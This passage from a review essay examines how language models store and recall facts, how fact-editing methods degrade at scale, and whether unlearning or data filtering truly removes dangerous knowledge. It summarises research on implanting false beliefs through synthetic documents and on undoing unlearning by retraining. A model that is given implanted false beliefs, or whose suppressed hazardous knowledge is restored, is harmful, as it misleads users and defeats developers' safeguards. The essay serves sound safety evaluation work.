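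One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three musicians formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded the fact, the researchers gave the model the article up to Paterson's name. The model either continued the text or answered a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the graded responses to either prompt were correct.

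The researchers counted the fact as known only if the model correctly answered four short questions without the article. It had to name the bassist in response to two differently worded questions and the band in response to the other two. The researchers ran this test with and without "thinking", their term for any reasoning a model produces before its answer.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 or 12 per cent with it. Failures to recall encoded facts made up more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors, and a larger share of the errors of stronger models. Larger models encoded many more facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 per cent with one billion parameters to 23 per cent with 27 billion.

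In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that weren't encoded. These models also became more consistent when they were right, which lucky guesses among more varied answers wouldn't explain. The facts also needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps retrieval.

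They reinterpret the reversal curse in the same way. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the article's direction and 74 per cent when it was reversed. But with multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could recognise the reversed answer but had trouble producing it. Thinking reduced GPT-5's recall gap from nine points to two.

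The title's metaphor suggests that each fact sits intact on a shelf and that the model has lost the key. Calderon and colleagues support part of this with good evidence that storage and access differ. They define encoding and recall by separate tests, and they filtered out facts that a model could easily guess. A model that can name Paterson from a text that doesn't mention him must have got the name from its weights.

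The shelf metaphor is harder to justify. The cue averages 116 words, so it supplies much of what the model needs. In an associative memory, a fuller cue produces a key closer to the stored one, so a weakly stored pair might be retrieved with the full cue but lost to interference from other pairs with a short question. If rare facts are weakly stored, removing the cue should hurt their recall most. Gemini-3-Pro fits this pattern. It encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited, but directly recalled 63.3 and 84.6 per cent of those encoded facts, respectively. If weak storage is the cause, more training on rare facts might help as much as better retrieval would.

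Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge also comes from the scoring, because a fact needs one success in two tries to count as encoded but four in four to count as known. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would be scored as encoding 99 per cent of facts and knowing 66 per cent, even if all the questions were equally hard. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this doesn't explain the whole gap, but it makes "encoded but not known" a less dramatic finding. The comparison between directions is more reliable, since the model has to pass two questions in each direction.

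Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. The tests compared models' overall success rates on each wording, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier work on paraphrases. A model could get entirely different facts wrong under two wordings and still have the same success rate on both, whereas a knowledge base would get the same facts wrong under both.

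### Changing a fact and what follows from it

Suppose an engineer changes the Space Needle's city to Paris, and a user then asks which country the tower is in or what language people speak around it. A well-designed database looks up the city and then the city's country, so its answers change automatically. Researchers test for these "ripple effects" in a language model by asking it such questions after an edit. Cohen and colleagues introduced a set of these tests and found that edits often failed to carry over to related questions.

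The masks suggest one reason. Some of the tasks Elhelo and colleagues used had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a landmark. They scored how cleanly they could remove a fact from one task without disturbing anything else, where 0 means perfect separation. The average was 0.25 for true-or-false judgements, but only 0.08 when the fact formed the second step of a two-step question. If the model uses largely separate components for that second step, an edit designed around a simple sentence could easily miss them. Facts may also depend on one another because a network stores them geometrically, in the relative positions of its embeddings.

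Part of the difficulty is deciding what else should change after an edit. Suppose researchers edit a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Seattle built the tower for the 1962 World's Fair, so should the model now say that Paris hosted the fair? This question doesn't arise with a database, because its designer has specified which answers depend on which rows. Nobody has done this for a language model, so a ripple test measures agreement with the experimenter's view of what should change.

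### Making thousands of edits

ROME's formula changes one fact at a time and limits the disturbance to others only on average. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, aims for a guarantee. It collects the keys of many facts that the engineer wants to preserve and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. If *P* is the matrix that projects onto these free directions, AlphaEdit permits only changes of the form Δ*P*. For a preserved key *k*, *Pk* is zero, so

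$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$$

and the layer's output for that key stays the same.

In the two-landmark memory, protecting the Eiffel Tower's key (0.6, 0.8) leaves one free direction, (0.8, −0.6). An engineer can still move the Space Needle to Paris by adding

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 0.4 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which changes the Space Needle's reading from (1, 0.6) to (0, 1) and leaves the Eiffel Tower's at (0.6, 1). But if the engineer also wants to protect a third landmark, with the key (0.96, 0.28), no free direction remains and no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have far more room, though still a limited amount. The guarantee also covers only the keys in the sample.

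Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits, applying them in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of edited CounterFact facts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
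| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

After 2,000 edits the method worked about as well as Fang and colleagues had reported, but the edits still affected other facts. Llama3-8B favoured the right answer for 69 per cent of neighbouring subjects, down from 89.5 per cent before editing.

By 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the new and old answers about as well as a coin toss would. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is strange, because it is hard to see how 5,000 more edits could repair the effects of the first 5,000. The score for the variety of its generated text also collapsed at 5,000 edits and recovered at 10,000. Something may have gone wrong in the 5,000-edit runs, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. The table is therefore better evidence that AlphaEdit becomes unreliable somewhere above 3,000 edits than that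 it fails at any particular number.

General abilities declined too, most clearly in Llama3-8B, which started with the highest scores. After 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The edited models also produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when their probability scores still looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

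Edits fail sooner when they are made in small batches. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied edits one at a time to Llama3-8B-Instruct, and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically lasted only a few hundred. A method that calculates all the edits together remained effective at 10,000. A database ends up the same whether its rows are entered one by one or all at once, but the result of editing these models depended on how the edits were grouped.

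Liu and colleagues removed this difference with some simple algebra. Leaving out two constants, the best joint change to the matrix for edits 1 to *j* is

$$\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^\top, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^\top$$

Here *K*₀ contains the keys to preserve, *k*ᵢ is the key of an edited fact, and *r*ᵢ is the error that the original matrix makes on that fact. Since *A* and *B* are sums, an editor can keep running totals, add each new fact as it arrives, and get the same matrix as if it had made all the edits at once. The paper proves that the size of the matrix then stays below a fixed limit. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the corresponding limit grows in proportion to the number of edits, and for AlphaEdit's approach it grows with the logarithm of that number. Sequential and simultaneous edits give exactly the same result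 when they are made to a single layer, or to several layers that the editor treats independently.

In Qwen3-8B, 91.3 per cent of 10,000 edits succeeded, and the MMLU score was 70.5 per cent, only two points lower than after the first 1,000. But only 49 per cent of the edits carried over to paraphrases. Locality, which measures whether the model keeps its original output for unrelated inputs, was already as low as 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8 per cent after 10,000. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the method prevents the model from collapsing but does not confine its edits to the intended facts.

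### Teaching a fact through documents

A model may repeat a new answer without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how far an implanted fact affects a model's other behaviour, which they call belief depth. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

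They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For the first, they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective. For the second, they used AlphaEdit. For the third, they had a language model write many varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the false fact as true, and trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

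The study measured depth along three lines:

| Property | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Generality | Practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, questions about indirect consequences, and rough estimates such as a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Robustness | Telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, asking it to criticise a text containing the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model |
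| Internal representation | Probes trained to separate true from false statements by their activations |

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompted models used the false fact in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The models trained on documents used the fact widely and usually defended it. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on six implanted facts.

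Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified facts from the documents as true and the original facts as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes found most of them, but missed all the events set after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five plausible earlier events. The researchers add that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false facts, since the invented documents used more words of surprise than normal text does.

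Training on documents also had limits. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a database, this would mean that two rows held different answers to the same question.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes single statements, so the researchers had to split a description of several paragraphs into separate sentences for it. The training documents could include many consequences of the fact, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced more general beliefs than paraphrases did. Training may therefore have changed many related answers directly, with less need for a single change to spread. Either way, training on 40,000 documents to change one fact is very different from updating a row in a database.

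### Making models more like databases

These failures might come more from current methods than from a permanent limit of neural networks. AlphaEdit lasts much longer than earlier editors, and keeping running totals extends that further. An engineer could also build separate records into the model.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, do roughly this. They give each edit an "address", a vector that determines which inputs should trigger it. The edited layer computes

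$$F(h) = Wh + Ug(h)$$

where *h* is the input to the layer's second matrix. Each column of *U* holds the change for one fact, and *g*(*h*) contains one gate per edit. A gate is exactly zero unless the input matches its address closely enough, so an edit has no effect on most inputs. The addresses come from training on paraphrases that should open the gate and on questions about the same subject that should not.

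Across three models and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each, 95.5 to 99.9 per cent of the edits worked on the original wording, and locality was between 98.1 and 100 per cent. But only 21.7 to 47.2 per cent of the edits worked on paraphrases, because the gates opened far less for rewordings. On one model, their average opening was 0.86 for the original requests and 0.057 for rewordings. Li and colleagues had made the edits separate, but the result behaved more like a lookup table than a knowledge base. AlphaEdit showed the opposite pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, where 81.3 per cent of its CounterFact edits worked on paraphrases but locality was 32.5 per cent.

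Another approach is to change how models learn facts. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, trained models on Wikipedia text and children's stories. They inserted 32 random token sequences into each kind of text, repeating each sequence 8,192 times. The models learned the sequences but completed them poorly when the opening of a Wikipedia sequence appeared at the end of a story, or the reverse. Since the sequences had nothing to do with the surrounding text, the models must have learned to associate each one with its usual setting.

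The researchers then added half of the sequences to the other kind of text and tested the models on the rest. With enough copies, the models could also complete the remaining sequences, which had appeared in only one kind of text. Training had taught them to separate sequences in general from their surroundings, as a database separates a fact from the form someone used to enter it. With 2,048 copies of each added sequence, the models gave the next token an average probability of about 0.998 or more, but Zhou and Zhang consider that much rewriting impractical for real data.

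Zhou and Zhang's alternative, CASCADE, cuts the training text into overlapping windows of many lengths, from 8 tokens to 1,024. At least one window then contains mostly the sequence, so the model has less opportunity to link it to the surrounding text. They report that this works better than rewriting. Elhelo and colleagues suggest including written reasoning in training, since reasoning already connects the components that serve different tasks.

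Both proposals address whether a model can retrieve a fact when asked a new kind of question. Neither has yet shown that an engineer could then change the fact once and have every answer that depends on it change too. Random sequences can't be used to test this, because nothing else depends on them.

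## Judging safety arguments that treat knowledge as stored records

An engineer who can't reliably change one fact in a model may still hope to remove a whole subject, such as the parts of virology that could help somebody build a weapon. Developers might use such a removal to justify releasing a model. Other safety arguments rely on a model's failure to answer a question, the claim that it can only look things up, or a full list of what it contains. Each of these arguments has a premise that comes from a memory metaphor.

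### The deletion argument

The case for unlearning as a safety measure runs roughly like this:

1. A model's dangerous knowledge is stored in particular weights.
2. Engineers have found that knowledge and erased it.
3. A model can't use knowledge that its weights don't contain.
4. So the model can't use the dangerous knowledge.

Some papers state parts of the argument before questioning it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write that developers can deal with attacks on a model's refusals "by ensuring that dangerous knowledge is not present in the weights". Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, describe unlearning as "a more fundamental approach to guaranteeing model safety". *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) makes the first premise explicit, saying that one way of choosing what to edit assumes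 that "knowledge is stored in specific, localized components of the network".

The knowledge-base metaphor supplies the first two premises, but most unlearning methods train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, rather than looking for anything like a database row. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training to make chosen texts less probable. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector and is designed to keep them unchanged on other text. The evidence for the second premise is therefore a fall in test scores, which could also happen if the information were still in the model.

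### Asking in another form

Ye and colleagues chose 200 famous people and applied several methods for unlearning facts about them to Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then asked about these people in four forms: an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and an open question that the model had to answer one character at a time. Answers to the last two forms use tokens that unlearning hadn't suppressed, such as "A" instead of "1947". The table shows the percentage fall in the probability of the right answer for Llama3.

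| Method | Open question | Blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| ROCR | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions by saying that it doesn't know. It worked best on open questions, the format closest to its training, and barely affected multiple choice, where the probability of the right answer fell from 71.5 to 67.4 per cent. It also cut the probability of right answers to open questions about other people by 48 per cent, so the model had partly learned to refuse questions in that format. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a similar but more stable method, train on plain text. They lost much of their effect when the answer required tokens different from those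 in that text.

The drops for multiple choice can't reach 100 per cent, because a model that guesses still gives the right letter some probability. But a deleted database row would be missing from every kind of query. The pattern looks more like what Elhelo and colleagues found, where some components serve a fact on only one task. They warn that unlearning aimed at one format may leave the others intact.

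ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), which Ye and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, did best in every column. It edits one matrix, with a protective projection like AlphaEdit's, so that the key for "Stephen King" leads to the model's representation of Donald Trump. The model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. The most effective method in the comparison therefore stops the model from recognising King, without trying to erase the facts about him. Even so, its effect was about three times as large on open questions as on multiple choice.

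### Training the model again

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the resulting weights should be the same, apart from chance, as if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the right answer, *θ* stands for the weights before unlearning, and *U* is the unlearning method. *I* is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity reveals anything about the other.

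Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Since the retraining doesn't teach the test facts, a model that gets them right must have kept them in some form.

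In Llama 3 8B, three unlearning methods, including RMU, lowered accuracy on facts from pretraining, but retraining brought it back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This result covers only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5 per cent.

The 88 per cent is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, the retrained one would score about 53. Guessing alone would score 25. The retrained model would therefore have recovered 28 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or about 80 per cent, which is still far too much for a method that is supposed to delete that knowledge.

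Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also found that forgetting was usually reversible. In the model Yi-6B, a gradient-ascent method that also tries to protect other outputs lowered accuracy on the target text from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71, depending on its strength. One round of retraining brought it back to about 77. But they retrained on the forgotten text, so the model may have learned some of it afresh. Their result shows that a little retraining can restore the behaviour, but Deeb and Roger's design gives better evidence that the information was never removed. Xu and colleagues also describe one case in which targeted forgetting seemed irreversible, with no serious damage to other abilities.

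Newer evaluations suggest that low scores straight after unlearning can be misleading. Many of them use the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous expertise. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of four models. On three of them, retraining restored the most accuracy for the methods with the best initial results. The unlearning method RMU brought the model Zephyr-7B close to chance, and retraining restored 28 percentage points. In one case, though, retraining partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken, rather than specifically restoring the target knowledge.

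*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar reversal on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. Zephyr scored 44.6 per cent originally, 27.0 after RMU, and 42.4 after further training. Models treated with three gradient-based methods stayed near 25 per cent throughout, but they also scored near 25 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the original model scored 58.6. These methods had damaged performance on nearly every subject, not just cybersecurity.

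Some recent methods do resist retraining. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining raised Zephyr's accuracy on biology questions from 26 to 51 per cent after NPO, but left it at 26 per cent after the paper's own method. This is real progress for developers worried about tampering, but it is weaker evidence of deletion because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method can make retraining slow or difficult without removing what the model knows.

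### How suppression can pass for removal

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the difference in networks like the toy models of superposition. Take the network that represents two landmarks with one number, *h*, which is positive for the Space Needle and negative for the Louvre. It reports the Louvre as ReLU(−*h*). An engineer who wants to stop these reports could erase the direction that carries the Louvre, but this sets *h* to zero and removes the Space Needle as well. The alternative is to change only the output, for instance to

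$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-h - 1)$$

A text with a Louvre value of 0.5 gives *h* = −0.5, and the output is now ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0. Reports about the Space Needle don't change. But *h* still differs between texts with and without the Louvre, and removing the −1 restores the reports about the Louvre.

Most unlearning methods penalise damage to other knowledge, which would favour the second solution whenever features overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* also sets a sensible standard for recovery. The network must again be able to tell texts that contain the feature from texts that don't, so a rise in the output alone isn't enough.

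*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to make the corresponding point about language models. The amount of information in the hidden states depends on the earlier layers, but how much of it an answer reveals depends on the last part of the network, which turns hidden states into tokens. Training can therefore stop a model's answers from revealing information that its hidden states still contain.

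More thorough unlearning may remove knowledge as well as wording. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in small steps from their original values to their unlearned ones. The model first stopped reproducing the text word for word and only later lost the knowledge behind it. An engineer who stops as soon as the model no longer reproduces the text may therefore leave that knowledge in place.

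A developer with good results can still make a useful claim without the word "deleted". The developer can report that the model's accuracy on the chosen subject was at chance in several question formats and stayed there after a stated amount of further training, while its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. People can test this claim without agreeing on where the knowledge was, because the claim fails if any of those measurements comes out differently.

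### Leaving the text out of training

Developers can avoid having to delete dangerous knowledge by leaving the material out of the training data. They can then support the claim that the model lacks this knowledge by pointing to what it was trained on, without locating anything in the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the main training set by dropping every document that contained two or more terms from a list of biological keywords. The filtered models performed at chance on questions related to biological threats when they scored each answer separately, without the alternatives in the prompt. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

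They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Further training on ordinary, unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, but it didn't improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats. Circuit breaking suppresses an ability, which can return when the suppression wears off, whereas a filtered model has much less of that ability to begin with.

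In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and bringing them back to the ordinary level took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, an unlearning method applied to trained models.

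Filtering can also fail, because a classifier must recognise material to remove it, and models can learn from the small amounts it misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They also note that some text improves an ability without containing knowledge of the subject, so even a perfect search for dangerous facts would miss some of the text that teaches a dangerous skill.

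The second leak is a counterexample to the third premise of the deletion argument, that a model can't use what its weights don't contain. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it. The filtered models did well because they could still read the abstract. Circuit breaking hindered this, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences they tested withstood supplied text combined with further training.

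### Training knowledge into removable weights

If ordinary training doesn't store a subject in one place, a developer can change the training so that it does. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that memorised examples were often dispersed across several layers and introduced an early method for directing them to chosen neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that deletion after ordinary training is "fundamentally limited", because memorised details and general abilities become entangled.

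Gradient routing is the best-studied approach. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every block for biology, and treated the training text in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but changed only the reserved weights.
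- A tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Retraining then took 350 steps to restore ordinary performance on biology, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 50 steps after RMU. Reserving the weights made training on general knowledge about 5 per cent less efficient.

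The method can also work when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too, which researchers call absorption. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the reserved weights were removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so roughly 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage fell as models grew, though the largest in that test had only 64 million parameters.

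In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. They measured removal by a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text as well as the GRAM model does after removal, so a ratio of 1 means nothing is missing.

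With accurate labels, GRAM came close to filtering at every model size. When half of the training data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model with its modules switched off had a ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM had a clear advantage here, but a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean the model was ignorant of those subjects. Restricted subjects share much of their language with everything else. In a test with children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still reached 0.65 on them. GRAM also lets some restricted text change the shared weights, because this improves performance when the module is on.

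Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They haven't tested how the later training that turns a model into an assistant affects the modules, and they measure how well the model predicts text, which is only a substitute for measuring what someone could do with it. Turning a module's contribution back up restores the ability, so the knowledge is gone only from copies released without the module, and the developer's own copy still has it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used routing on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but it removes unwanted behaviour learned in later training rather than knowledge from pretraining.

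In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used much finer units. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article removable. They put the removable parts in the feed-forward layers because, they say, these are "the site of knowledge and memorization in transformers". The method doesn't depend on this being true of ordinary models, since its own training creates the arrangement.

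Every feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool it activates. Switching off one article's 100 neurons and activating those of the most similar article instead removed most facts that only the first article contained, while facts that other articles also mentioned survived. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article.

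The neurons here aren't records, even though the system looks like a database with six million rows. Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles on average, and two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 neurons, so permanently zeroing one article's neurons would slightly damage most of the other articles. Only the combination of neurons is unique to an article, and it works more like an address than a record. If the operator merely stops using that combination, the information stays in the weights.

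After retraining without an article, the model could also predict some facts that had appeared only there, apparently because it had inferred them from related material. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) helps to explain why this isn't a failure of the method. It defines untraining as removing the effect of particular examples, and unlearning as removing the wider knowledge or behaviour that the examples illustrate. A publisher who wants an article taken out needs untraining, but somebody worried about a model's knowledge of weapons needs unlearning, which removing every listed document may not achieve.

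### Taking a wrong answer for ignorance

A second argument starts from a model's silence:

1. If the model knew the answer, it would give it when asked.
2. It doesn't give the answer.
3. So it doesn't know.

The first premise holds for lookup tables and knowledge bases, because a query that matches an entry returns it. In the interpretability version of the argument, a researcher searches the network, finds no record, and concludes that the knowledge is absent.

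*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) relies on the first version when it says that multiple-choice accuracy reflects whether a model has "truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". *K-Bench* (2026) says that methods that change weights generally make this assumption, treating answers to a set of test questions as "a sufficient indicator of residual knowledge". A single test isn't sufficient, because models often fail to recall facts that they can supply with a fuller cue, and Ye and colleagues' results show how much a model's answers depend on the form of the question.

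Looking inside the model doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail to recover the answers from models treated with RMU, although carefully written prompts still can. A probe reads the activations that particular prompts produce, and the knowledge may be in weights that don't affect those activations. Switching off a suspected neuron and seeing no effect also proves little, because networks often have backup components.

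Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right, whereas random guessing would get 25. They therefore left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Without that step, a model that knew no biology could look fairly knowledgeable, and a developer might keep trying to delete knowledge the model never had.

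Failed tests are better evidence that a model lacks a fact when the tests are more varied. Suppose a model that knows the fact still fails any one test 30 per cent of the time. A single failure is then weak evidence, and if the tests were independent, the model would fail four in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model trained to refuse a subject may fail all four for the same reason, so the set should include tests that refusal can't affect, such as retraining on unrelated facts.

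The most informative comparison is with a model that never saw the material. If both models do equally badly in every format and relearn the subject equally slowly, "the model doesn't know this" is a fair summary of the evidence. Few developers can afford to train a second large model, so models trained on filtered data are useful as references even for people who don't plan to release one.

### Saying that a model only looks things up

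A more reassuring argument accepts that the knowledge is there and denies that it matters:

1. A model only returns what was in its training data.
2. People could find that material without the model.
3. So the model doesn't let anybody do anything new.

The first premise is that a memory, like a lookup table, returns only what someone entered. O'Brien and colleagues use a narrower form of the reasoning in a footnote about models that can search for dangerous information. They say these models are "likely to offer limited uplift" because a person could use the same search tool directly.

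That reasoning is reasonable for their own experiment, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the right abstract. A model that answered them did little that its user couldn't do. The reasoning is less convincing when the task requires somebody to find the right ten papers among thousands, notice that two of them disagree, and adapt a method to different equipment. Even if every sentence the model needs is public, the person might still be unable to do the work alone.

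The first premise is also not true in general. Models play legal moves in positions missing from their training data and prove theorems that nobody had proved. Even with simple facts, Ghosal and colleagues' retrained model could predict details from an article it had never seen. Even if critics call all this approximate retrieval, a model that can produce a new proof may also produce a new method for something harmful.

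Pure retrieval would not be harmless either. A telephone directory sorted by number contains the same information as an ordinary one, yet it lets someone with a caller's number quickly find the caller's name and address. The second premise therefore has to cover how much effort it takes to find information, as well as whether the information is available.

Anyone claiming that a model is harmless should therefore name a task and compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary search. If the two groups do equally well, that supports the claim for that model, that task and people of that skill level. The result doesn't depend on whether the model retrieved its answers or worked them out, but the comparison needs repeating when a more capable model arrives.

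### Listing everything a model contains

The knowledge-base metaphor also makes complete inspection look like a route to safety, whether or not anyone defends the argument in this form:

1. Everything a model might do comes from something stored in it.
2. An inspector can list everything stored.
3. So the list reveals everything the model might do.

The file of weights is, in one sense, already the list. It contains every number in the network and, with the program that runs it, determines the model's probabilities for any prompt. But nobody could run the model on every possible prompt, and reading the numbers doesn't show what they do for each one. An inspector would want a list, in words, of what each part contributes, such as facts and skills.

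Even an accurate list of that kind would leave out how the facts combine. A thousand facts form almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the inspector would have to work out which of these combinations lead to something new.

An inventory of what each part of a model does alone doesn't always show how the parts work together. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with low-rank adapters, small additions to a finished model's weights, with one adapter for each restricted subject. Used one at a time, the modules and the adapters performed about equally well. When the researchers switched on all four adapters together, predictions of virology text became worse, whereas GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone. Training had never activated all of GRAM's modules at once, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference.

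The first premise also has a problem, because part of what a model does depends on things outside it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the facts about biological threats but used them once a prompt supplied them. Even a complete list of the weights' contents would have omitted those facts. A model with access to search or other programs can draw on far more.

A list of the facts a model knows can also leave out its abilities. Rathi and Radford's filtered models knew very little medicine, but a probe on their activations could still distinguish medical tokens from others nearly as well as a probe on an ordinary model. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. An inspector looking for medical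 facts would have missed an ability that made the models easier to control.

Inspection can still support limited claims. Finding a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model has it, provided that tests of the model's behaviour confirm the finding. How much a search that finds nothing shows depends on how well the method has performed on cases where the answer is known. *LACUNA* (2026) provides such cases by training personal details into a chosen 5 per cent of a model's weights, so that researchers can check whether an unlearning method acts on the right weights. When only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights were used, neither of its two models memorised enough details to be useful.

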